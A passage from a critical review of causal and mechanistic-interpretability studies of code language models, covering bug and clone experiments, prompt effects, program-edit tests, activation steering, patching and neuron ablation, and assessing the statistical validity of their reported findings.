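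As with edited reviews, a researcher can average the differences between the model's results on the buggy and fixed versions, without a propensity score. Matching on the score can even make the estimate noisier, because it may pair a fixed method with an unrelated buggy method of similar length, although the buggy version of the same method is available. The edit may have changed more than the bug, and adjusting for the metrics in docode only partly corrects for this, since they do not capture everything a developer may have changed. The result also applies only to bugs that somebody found and fixed.

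Adjustment is useful when there is no second version to compare, as with continuous integration, the practice of merging and testing code changes frequently. According to Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models*, earlier observational studies had credited it with better software quality. Soares and colleagues then found that project age was a confounder, because mature projects are more likely both to adopt continuous integration and to have good quality for other reasons. Nobody can rerun a project's history without continuous integration, so the researchers had to adjust for the project's age.

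### Near-duplicate code

In scenarios C and D, Palacio and colleagues used clones, which are pieces of code that do the same thing. Type II clones differ only in details such as names, types, layout and comments, while type III clones differ more. The researchers could not divide these programs into treated and untreated ones, so the treatment was the number of edits needed to turn one clone into the other (the Levenshtein distance). The outcome was the difference between the two clones' cross-entropies.

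For type II clones, the estimated effects were 0.63 for the plain recurrent network, 0.87 for the gated recurrent network and 0.56 for GPT-2. Palacio and colleagues conclude that such clones affect cross-entropy, and in their introduction they attribute this to clones in the training data. But the clones were in the test collections, and the models had been trained on CodeSearchNet, so the experiment measures how models respond to different versions of the same code, not what they learn from duplicates.

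The estimates are also uncertain. The placebo and subset tests were not possible with only 666 methods. Palacio and colleagues describe the results of the other two tests as stable, but the simulated hidden confounder roughly halved the effects, to 0.29, 0.43 and 0.27. The size of this drop depends on how strong the simulated confounder is, so it does not refute the effects, but it does not suggest that they are stable.

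Using the number of subwords as an instrumental variable reduced the estimates to less than 0.002. The instrument is probably invalid, because the number of subwords would have to affect the difference in cross-entropy only through the number of edits. Palacio and colleagues treat the same variable as a direct influence on cross-entropy in the program-repair scenario. It is more plausibly a confounder here too, since longer methods allow both more edits and larger differences in cross-entropy.

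For type III clones, the estimates were −0.10, 0.11 and −0.27, and Palacio and colleagues found no consistent effect. They say the instrumental variable pushed these estimates towards zero, but their table lists the resulting estimates as −0.18, 0.72 and −0.25. The signs may be inconsistent because the order of the clones in each pair is arbitrary. Swapping them would reverse a signed difference in cross-entropy but leave the number of edits unchanged. Taking the absolute difference would avoid this.

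### Layers and units

GPT-2 models with more layers made better predictions. The number of layers had a correlation of −0.485 with cross-entropy and 0.725 with the probability of block tokens. The estimated causal effects were −0.0124 and 0.018, respectively. Palacio and colleagues judge the effects on token probabilities to be close to zero and take this as evidence of confounding, probably by the size of the methods.

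The scales differ again, because a correlation has no units, while a regression estimate is the change in the outcome for each additional unit of treatment, presumably one layer here. Going from 6 to 24 layers adds 18 layers, so an effect of 0.018 per layer amounts to 0.32 in total, which is a large change in a probability. The number of units in the gated networks ranged from 512 to 2,048, so the estimate of −0.000005 per unit for block tokens adds up to about −0.008 over the whole range, which is still small.

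Method size is also unlikely to be a confounder, because it would have to influence the number of layers, which Palacio and colleagues chose themselves. If they tested all sizes of a model on the same methods, method size was identical in every comparison. A more serious limitation is that GPT-2 came in only three sizes. With one training run for each, an unusually good or bad run could look like an effect of the number of layers.

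### Masked syntax nodes and masked random tokens

Scenario G tests whether the BERT-type model has learned the structure of Python. A parser first converts each program into an abstract syntax tree, whose nodes represent elements such as strings, loops and `if` statements. Palacio and colleagues then mask the tokens of one type of node in one copy of the program, and a similar number of random tokens in another. After the model fills in the gaps, the researchers measure how similar each result is to the original program's syntax tree.

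With one of the paper's similarity measures, which runs from 0 to 1, the estimated effects were −0.17 for strings, −0.15 for Boolean operators, −0.12 for `if` statements and −0.03 for comparison operators. The meaning of the signs is unclear because it depends on which condition counts as the treatment, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The stated finding is that masking random tokens affects predictions more than masking syntax nodes, which suggests that syntax nodes are easier to fill in, but the discussion describes tokens from syntax nodes as no easier to predict than random ones.

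A related study by the same group supports the interpretation in the discussion. In *Which Syntactic Capabilities Are Statistically Learned by Masked Language Models for Code?*, Velasco, Palacio and colleagues (2024) tested two popular code models by masking syntax nodes and reported negative effects of node types on accuracy. They conclude that the models fail to predict some syntactic elements.

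A model may predict syntax nodes poorly because of how they are masked, even if it has knowledge of syntax. Masking all the tokens of a long string hides a continuous stretch of code, while random masks usually leave neighbouring tokens visible, which helps the model fill the gap. A stricter control would mask random stretches of the same length. The adjustment for software metrics does not correct for this difference, since both masked versions come from the same program.

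The refutation results for this scenario also contain errors. The subset test column should match the original estimates, but it has values near zero, as a placebo test should. It also has one entry of 5.91, an impossible effect on a similarity score that can't exceed 1.

### Galeras and the effect of prompts

Other causal studies of code models examine how the wording of a prompt affects the generated code. *Benchmarking and Explaining Large Language Model-based Code Generation* (2023) analyses this relation to advise users on how to adjust their prompts. The group behind docode built Galeras, a benchmark for such studies, which Rodriguez-Cardenas, Palacio and colleagues describe in *Benchmarking Causal Study to Interpret Large Language Models for Source Code* (2023).

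Galeras consists of Python methods from popular GitHub projects, with measurements of possible confounders such as length and complexity. All the methods come from changes that developers made between January 2022 and January 2023. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues assumed that ChatGPT had not seen these changes in training and so could not repeat memorised code. After removing duplicates, they had about 227,000 methods. They sampled about 3,000 for each of five test sets, which cover completing code, summarising it and writing descriptions of changes.

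In the case study, ChatGPT completed methods after one of three prompts. The control prompt only asked it to complete the code. The first alternative also asked it to return only code. The second was a sequence of two prompts, which included a description of the method and asked ChatGPT to remove comments and optimise the code. The outcome was the similarity between the generated code and the original. The estimated effect was about −5 percentage points for the first alternative and about +3 for the second.

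The 2026 study by Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues introduces CausalSE, which extends docode to other questions in software engineering. The study repeats the experiment on GPT-3, a very old model by then, using about 2,900 methods from Galeras. One alternative prompt contained only the method's signature (its name and parameters). The other contained the beginning of the code, a description and a request to return only code. The outcome was the normalised edit distance from the original code, so lower values are better.

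Both studies estimated the effects in three ways: matching, weighting, and stratification, which compares programs within groups with similar propensity scores. The raw difference is the average for the alternative prompt minus the average for the control.

| Model and prompt | Raw difference | Stratification | Weighting | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, code only (similarity) | −5 points | −5.1 | −5.1 | −3.7 |
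| ChatGPT, with description (similarity) | +3 points | +3.3 | +3.3 | +6.9 |
| GPT-3, signature only (distance) | 0.0090 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 | 0.0042 |
| GPT-3, with description (distance) | −0.0083 | −0.0083 | −0.0083 | −0.0098 |

Adjusting for the properties of the programs, by stratification or weighting, barely changed the raw differences. This is expected because the same collection of programs received all three prompts, so a program's length or complexity could not influence which prompt it received.

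The 2026 study nevertheless concludes that associations between prompts and performance disappear after controlling for confounders. Only matching supports this, with *p*-values of 0.42 and 0.29, whereas the other two methods have *p*-values of 0.001. For the prompt with a description, the effect estimated by matching is larger than the raw difference. The lack of significance is therefore due to the noise of this estimator rather than the removal of confounding. Matching was also unreliable in the Galeras study, where it estimated a 298% effect on similarity for a placebo treatment that should have had none.

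The effect on edit distance is small, but the size of the effect depends on the measure. Average cosine similarity was 0.526 for the control prompt, 0.434 for the signature alone and 0.577 with the description. The study calls this comparison unclear, although the bootstrapped standard deviation of each average is below 0.005.

A difference in results between two prompts also doesn't show which part of the prompt caused it. The Galeras study attributes the better results of the prompt with a description purely to the information in that description. But the prompt also contained other instructions, and in the GPT-3 experiment, similar instructions may have shortened the answers. GPT-3 generated 85 words on average after the control prompt and 60 after the one with a description, while the original methods had 60. Some of the improvement may come from leaving out explanations. To isolate the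 effect of the description, one could add it without changing any other instruction.

The GPT-3 study also tried prompt length as an instrumental variable and estimated an effect of 0.14 for both prompts. This is more than 15 times the raw difference for the signature-only prompt and has the wrong sign for the other. Prompt length is not a valid instrument here because it depends on the chosen prompt and may affect the output directly. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues call these estimates inconclusive and warn that reversing or omitting a single arrow in a causal graph can substantially change the result.

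## Edited programs and interventions inside code models

In the paired collections of buggy and fixed code, developers wrote the fixed versions and may have changed several things at once. A researcher can instead make one chosen edit and run the model on both versions, as with edited reviews. These edits are easier to check in code than in English. A parser rejects broken syntax, a compiler or type checker can find inconsistent types, and tests show whether the program still gives the right answers. Amini and colleagues, by contrast, needed a native speaker to judge their edited Spanish sentences.

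### One function, three edits

This Python function charges children under 12 a flat fare and adds a charge per kilometre for everyone else:

```
def fare(age, km):
    base = 3
    rate = 2
    if age < 12:
        return base
    else:
        return base + rate * km
```

Renaming `rate` to `xqvtz` throughout is an invariance test. The fares stay the same, so a model that predicts the function's output should not change its answer. A model that completes the function should write `xqvtz` where it would have written `rate`. Swapping the lines `base = 3` and `rate = 2` is another invariance test. Neither line uses the other's variable, so the fares don't change.

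Reversing the condition to `age >= 12` changes the fares. A ten-year-old travelling 5 kilometres now pays 13 instead of 3. This is therefore a sensitivity test, and a competent model should predict the new output. Also swapping the two `return` lines restores the original fares. In a completion task, the researcher can cut the function off right after the condition. The model should then continue with `return base` after `age < 12`, but with `return base + rate * km` after `age >= 12`.

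These checks are limited because tests cover only some inputs and no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, point out that Python and TypeScript programs can inspect their own source code, so even renaming a variable could in principle change what a program does. A program can also pass every test and still look unlike anything a person would write. If a model fails on the version with `xqvtz`, the cause may be the strange name rather than an inability to follow variables in ordinary code.

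### Testing programming concepts

In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) tested ten models with edits of this kind. They express each concept as predicates, statements that are true or false of a program. For control flow, one predicate is that the order of independent statements does not matter. For data flow, the completed code should use only variables that are in scope, meaning available at that point. For naming, the program's behavior should not depend on its variable names. They also list data types as a concept but did not test it, because they used Python, which does not enforce declared types.

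They made five edits, each of which preserves what the program does:

| Edit | How it works | Program pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random names | Give each variable a random five-character name | 1,724 |
| Shuffled names | Exchange names among the variables | 1,724 |
| If-else flip | Negate the condition and swap the two branches | 1,103 |
| Independent swap | Exchange two blocks that do not affect each other | 1,624 |
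| Def-use break | When a variable receives a second value, use a new random name from there on | 299 |

Several precautions keep the edits narrow. Function parameters keep their names, because other code may refer to them by name. The flip applies only to conditions without method calls, since a call might change the program's state. A data-flow analysis, which traces where each value goes, finds the blocks that are safe to exchange.

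The programs are reference solutions from HumanEval, MBPP and CodeContests, three collections of programming problems with tests. Hooda and colleagues edited each solution, ran the tests to confirm that the edited version still worked, and cut both versions at the same place. They cut right after the condition for the flip, and removed the last quarter of the program for the other edits. The model then completed both versions, and they used the tests to check whether each completion was correct. Unlike docode, this procedure doesn't require the model's token probabilities.

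For a program *x* and its edited version *x*′, the mutation effect is

ME = | *A*(*x*′) − *A*(*x*) |

where *A* is 1 if the completed program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. The average over programs resembles an ATE, but it uses absolute differences. The table gives this average for CodeContests, rounded to the nearest percent:

| Model | Original accuracy | Random names | Shuffled names | If-else flip | Independent swap | Def-use break |
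|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 13B | 44 | 17 | 21 | 31 | 6 | 23 |
| Llama 2 7B | 25 | 29 | 25 | 30 | 13 | 34 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29 | 24 | 24 | 30 | 9 | 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 40 | 17 | 18 | 29 | 9 | 26 |
| Code Llama 7B | 39 | 22 | 22 | 27 | 9 | 20 |
| Code Llama 13B | 41 | 21 | 23 | 33 | 7 | 29 |
| Code Llama 34B | 50 | 17 | 18 | 32 | 7 | 27 |
| PaLM 2 64B | 39 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 8 | 23 |
| PaLM 2 340B | 47 | 16 | 18 | 27 | 8 | 19 |
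| PaLM 2-S* 24B | 47 | 13 | 16 | 29 | 5 | 18 |

On HumanEval and MBPP combined, the flip (16% to 25%) and the def-use break (5% to 22%) had smaller effects, while the effects of the other edits were broadly similar. These def-use figures come from only 22 programs. Hooda and colleagues conclude that the models do not fully understand control flow and data flow.

The mutation effect counts problems that the model solves in only one version, whether original or edited, so it can be large even when accuracy doesn't change. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes the effects as accuracy drops. Suppose a model solves 300 of 1,000 problems in both versions, 100 only in the original version, 100 only in the edited one, and 500 in neither. Its accuracy is 40% on both versions. The paper's method leaves out problems that the model fails in both versions, so the mutation effect is 200 out of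 500, also 40%. The caption to the results describes a different selection, which keeps only problems the model could solve in their original form. This would also inflate the effect, because a model that solved some problems partly by luck would tend to do worse on any second version.

The independent swap is close to a harmless edit, so it gives a rough baseline for such effects. Its effect on CodeContests is 5% to 13%, compared with 26% to 33% for the flip, so the models seem to have particular trouble with reversed conditions. This may be because they saw fewer of them in training. In StarCoder's training data, `>` is 3.8 times as common as its opposite, `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` lowered correctness by 16.92%, while the reverse replacement lowered it by 1.48%. The other two pairs of operators showed the same asymmetry, which resembles the Pythia models' early preference for the more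 frequent "is".

Larger models were less sensitive to new names. Hooda and colleagues report a similar trend for control flow, but it does not appear in their CodeContests results, where the effect of the flip rose from 27% for the smallest Code Llama to 32% for the largest. The effect of the def-use break is also hard to attribute to data flow alone, since the break introduces a random name. All ten models date from 2023, so these figures are for an early generation of code models.

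### The smallest edit that changes a prediction

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021) explain a single prediction by searching for a code edit that reverses it. They apply this to BERT-type classifiers that review code changes at Facebook. In one example, a developer makes many changes, including replacing the function `genStoreHandle` with `genHandle`, and the classifier predicts that the program will become slower. The search finds that replacing `genHandle` with `genSimple` would reverse the prediction, so the developer knows to look at `genHandle`.

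The search masks one token and has a masked language model propose replacements. If none of them reverses the prediction, it tries combinations of two tokens, then more, always replacing every occurrence of a name together. In a valid explanation, the prediction changes, the correct answer changes too, and the edited code looks natural. The search cannot check whether the correct answer has changed, so it relies on the classifier being accurate on natural code.

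Three engineers and researchers at Facebook found 25 of 30 explanations useful and correctly judged in 26 cases whether the classifier's prediction was right. Even nonsensical explanations were informative, because participants took them as a sign that the prediction was wrong. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped.

This search keeps only edits that reverse a prediction, so it cannot measure how strongly a concept such as control flow affects predictions in general. Hooda and colleagues can estimate this because they choose the edit before seeing the model's answer and also count the programs where the edit has no effect.

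### Steering type predictions

In Python and TypeScript, a programmer can declare a variable's type, for example `age: int` for an integer. Lucchetti and Guha studied how StarCoderBase, a code model, fills in such declarations in real programs from GitHub. They chose cases the model got right, then renamed variables, renamed types or deleted other declarations until it got them wrong. None of these edits changes which type is correct.

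They then tried to correct the errors by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's representations. For each layer, the steering vector is the average difference between the representations of the original and edited programs, at the last token before the prediction:

**t** = average of [ **h**(original) − **h**(edited) ]

They added these vectors in five adjacent layers while the model processed edited versions of other programs. As a control, they added random vectors. The table shows the percent accuracy of the one-billion-parameter version. Accuracy before steering was zero because the test set contained only cases the model had gotten wrong.

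| Edit | Python, steered | Python, random | TypeScript, steered | TypeScript, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed types | 90 | 10 | 75 | 11 |
| Removed declarations | 48 | 20 | 41 | 31 |
| Renamed variables | 24 | 17 | 29 | 26 |
| All three | 36 | 16 | 51 | 11 |

Vectors computed from TypeScript corrected 85% of the errors that renaming types caused in Python, nearly as many as vectors computed from Python. Fine-tuning the model on these Python errors worked about as well as steering. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the model has a general mechanism for predicting types in both languages, and that unusual code can fail to activate it.

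The results for renamed types support this well, since the same vector corrected errors involving many different types. The results for renamed variables support it less well. When `config` becomes `__tmp0`, the model loses a real clue to the variable's type, and a single vector used for every program cannot restore it. In the version with seven billion parameters, steering beat random vectors by a wider margin (20% against 11% in Python), but it still left most of these errors uncorrected. The test set contained only errors, so the experiment also doesn't show whether steering would spoil correct predictions.

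### When names contradict the code

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote 45 short Python functions, each in three versions. In the original version, the names and comments correctly describe the code, for example as a check for even numbers. In the second, "odd" replaces "even" in the name or comment. In the third, only the code changes, for instance to compare with 1 instead of 0.

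Four models with seven or eight billion parameters, including CodeLlama and Llama 3.1, predicted the code's output. Accuracy was 39.7 percentage points lower on average when the words and the code conflicted, and many of the wrong answers matched the misleading words. The drop probably overstates the effect of misleading names in general, because Abdelsalam and colleagues included only conflicts that misled at least one of the models.

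They used activation patching between two versions of a function, one token and one layer at a time, to find where the conflict affects the answer. The edited words had the same number of tokens in both versions, so later tokens kept their positions. A recovery score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it moved the model's preference between the two possible outputs fully to that of the other version.

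The edited words had a median recovery of 1.01, peaking around layer 2, and the last token had a median of 1.00, peaking around layers 23 to 26. A few other tokens, such as the `0` in a test for even numbers, reached a median of 0.52, usually around layers 10 and 11.

The scores near 1 are largely a result of the experiment's design. If the edited words are the only difference, swapping them before attention has moved any information is equivalent to running the other program. Swapping the last token near the top of the model replaces almost everything the model uses to compute its answer. The tokens between the edited words and the last token are more informative. Abdelsalam and colleagues counted only those tokens with a recovery of at least 0.3, which raises their median, but the order of the layers was similar with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. Swaps in both directions also gave similar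 results.

The models then wrote tests for the same functions. Conflicts reduced the share of correct tests by 18.5 to 43.9 percentage points. The patching results were similar, except that information about the conflict also passed through tokens of the test that the model was writing.

### Following a variable to its value

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) study the closest counterpart to agreement with attractors in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*. They trained a small transformer (12 layers, 37.8 million parameters) on artificial 17-line programs. A program might contain the lines `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q` and then ask for the value of `z`. Other assignments in the program don't affect `z` but can mislead the model, much as "cabinets" can mislead a model choosing the verb after "the key to the cabinets".

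The trained model answered over 99.9% of new programs correctly. Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions to trace how it found the answer. The source program differed only in the starting number. The number moved from `8` to the `b` in `q = b`, then to the `q` in `z = q`, and finally to the end of the program. Attention heads in layers 6 to 9 carried the number between lines, and heads in layer 11 carried it to the position of the answer.

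Midway through training, the model reached 56% accuracy, mostly by choosing numbers from the first two lines. The finished model still used part of this shortcut. When the answer was on the first line and the chain had at least two steps, the model often moved the number straight to the end of the program. Its near-perfect accuracy alone didn't reveal that it reached answers in two ways. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to follow variables, but not that large code models do it the same way.

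### Closing brackets

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, tested seven models on prompts such as `print(str(str(123`, which needs three closing parentheses. The models' tokenizers have a single token for each run of one to four closing parentheses, so the model has to choose between `)`, `))`, `)))` and `))))`. All the GPT-2 models failed on every prompt that needed four.

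They then measured which of these tokens each attention head and neuron favoured. In CodeLlama-7b, head 0 in layer 30 was right almost 100% of the time, while the whole model averaged 96%. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) had earlier compared this head with head 24 in layer 27, which always favours two parentheses. Head 24 therefore helps the model when two is the right number and hurts its predictions when the right number is three or four.

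Rai and colleagues conclude that models fail because unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. They tested this by multiplying the activations of the most reliable components by factors of 1.1 to 2. Accuracy rose from 0% to around 100% in some models, without harming performance on HumanEval. This is good evidence that those models already had components able to choose the right answer. But within each task, the prompts differed only in a three-digit number, so the components may count repetitions of `str(` rather than track brackets in general.

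Ablation gives more direct evidence about which components a model needs. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), a language model gave `>` a probability of 0.547 after `< u , v`. Disabling one small part of the model reduced this to 0.158, disabling another reduced it to 0.243, and disabling both reduced it to 0.046. Much of the lost probability went to other closing symbols, so the model still seemed to detect that something needed closing, but not which kind of bracket.

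*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) identifies 26 attention heads and feed-forward layers that together complete brackets. The eight heads in the bottom layer can largely replace one another, so disabling all eight does far more damage than the sum of their individual effects. This kind of redundancy also complicated single-neuron tests of agreement. A probe could predict how deeply the brackets were nested even before the model was trained, so a successful probe for nesting depth isn't evidence that the model has learned to match brackets.

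### Disabling neurons for one programming language

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, looked for neurons that a model needs for one programming language but not for others. For each language, they scored a neuron by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the prediction error. A neuron counted as specific to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other. They then set these neurons to zero and had the model write programs.

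The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each figure is the percentage of problems for which at least one of three attempts passed the tests. The last column gives the score in the target language after disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Disabled neurons | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.56 | 49.39 | 46.34 | 34.76 | 40.85 | – |
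| 2,290 for C++ | 6.71 | 31.71 | 48.17 | 25.00 | 31.10 | 31.10 |
| 1,008 for Java | 43.29 | 27.44 | 45.12 | 35.32 | 45.73 | 51.22 |
| 4,656 for Python | 29.26 | 36.58 | 7.93 | 26.83 | 9.15 | 37.80 |
| 315 for Go | 38.41 | 49.39 | 44.51 | 4.27 | 43.90 | 32.93 |

Disabling just 0.023% of the model's neurons removed most of its ability in Go. In the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, disabling the Go neurons reduced the score from 71.34% to 4.27%. Disabling the Python neurons in Llama damaged its performance in JavaScript almost as badly as in Python, so Yin and colleagues' claim that disabling a language's neurons has minimal impact on other languages does not hold for Python.

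LAPE, a method developed for human languages, worked poorly in the same test. It selects neurons by how unevenly they activate across languages. Disabling its Python neurons reduced the Python score only to 42.77%, and disabling its JavaScript neurons raised the JavaScript score to 47.06%. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) had more success with LAPE when measuring how well models predict code in 11 programming languages, but could not isolate effective neurons for all of them. Yin and colleagues suggest that shared constructs such as `for` loops make programming languages harder to separate than human ones.

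### A feature for correct code

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) intervened on directions instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a much larger set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single property. In Gemma-2-2b, a general language model, Tahimic and Cheng selected a feature that was active more often before correct solutions to MBPP problems than before incorrect ones.

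Adding this feature's direction corrected 4.04% of the wrong solutions but broke 14.66% of the right ones. At these rates, steering every solution would help overall only if more than 78% of them were wrong. Tahimic and Cheng therefore recommend steering only when another feature predicts an error. That feature had an F1 score of 0.821, which combines the share of errors it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The score is less impressive than it looks, because calling every solution wrong would score about the same if 70% of them were wrong.

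They also altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write the first feature's direction into its representations. This made 83.6% of the previously correct solutions wrong, compared with 19.0% for a control feature that did not distinguish right from wrong solutions. After the change, the model often produced only comments or nothing at all, and the feature mainly promotes spaces, tabs and comments. The model therefore needs the direction, but possibly to format code or start writing it rather than to make it correct.

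### How program structure compares with agreement

Bracket matching, variable scope and type consistency all resemble agreement, since an earlier part of the text restricts what can come later and other material can mislead the model:

| | What determines the answer | What can mislead the model |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | The subject's number | A nearer noun with a different number |
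| Brackets | The brackets still open | Brackets already closed |
| Variables | The assignment that reaches this line | Assignments to other variables |
| Types | How the program uses the variable | A name that suggests another type |

The last row differs from the others because names carry meaning. In good code, a variable called `count` usually holds a number, so a model that uses the name is not making a mistake, unlike a model that makes a verb agree with "cabinets". Names become misleading only when they conflict with the code or someone replaces them. Replacing real words with "wug" in an agreement test removes familiar word pairings but leaves the grammar intact, whereas replacing `config` with `__tmp0` removes information that a programmer would also want.

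Dependencies can also be much longer in code than in natural language. A type's definition may be hundreds of tokens from its use, whereas a subject and its verb are in the same sentence. In the programs that Lucchetti and Guha steered, a single renaming often changed the text in several places. Swapping one token's representation reproduces such an edit poorly, because the old name remains elsewhere. Abdelsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their functions short and limiting each edit to one or two places.

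Finally, a function can be completed correctly in many ways, whereas an agreement test compares just two verb forms, such as "is" and "are". Hooda and colleagues and Yin and colleagues therefore judge the finished program by running tests, which allow any working solution but give only a pass or a fail. Patching requires a finer measure, so Abdelsalam and colleagues compare two candidate outputs, as agreement tests do. This works for questions with short, definite answers but is harder to apply to a whole function.

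Researchers have used edits, steering, patching and ablation on code, although Abdelsalam and colleagues note that methods for studying a model's internal mechanisms "have rarely been applied in software engineering". Tahimic and Cheng's weight change is the closest of these interventions to erasure, but it removes one direction found with a sparse autoencoder, whereas amnesic probing starts from a labeled property.

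Variable types would suit such a test because a type checker can supply the labels. A researcher could erase a variable's type with LEACE and check whether the model starts to use the variable in ways its type does not allow. With AlterRep, the researcher could change the encoded type from number to text and check whether text operations become more probable. Both tests would need training programs in which the same names appear with different types. Otherwise the classifier could learn to recognise names such as `count`, and the intervention would remove or change the name's meaning along with the type.
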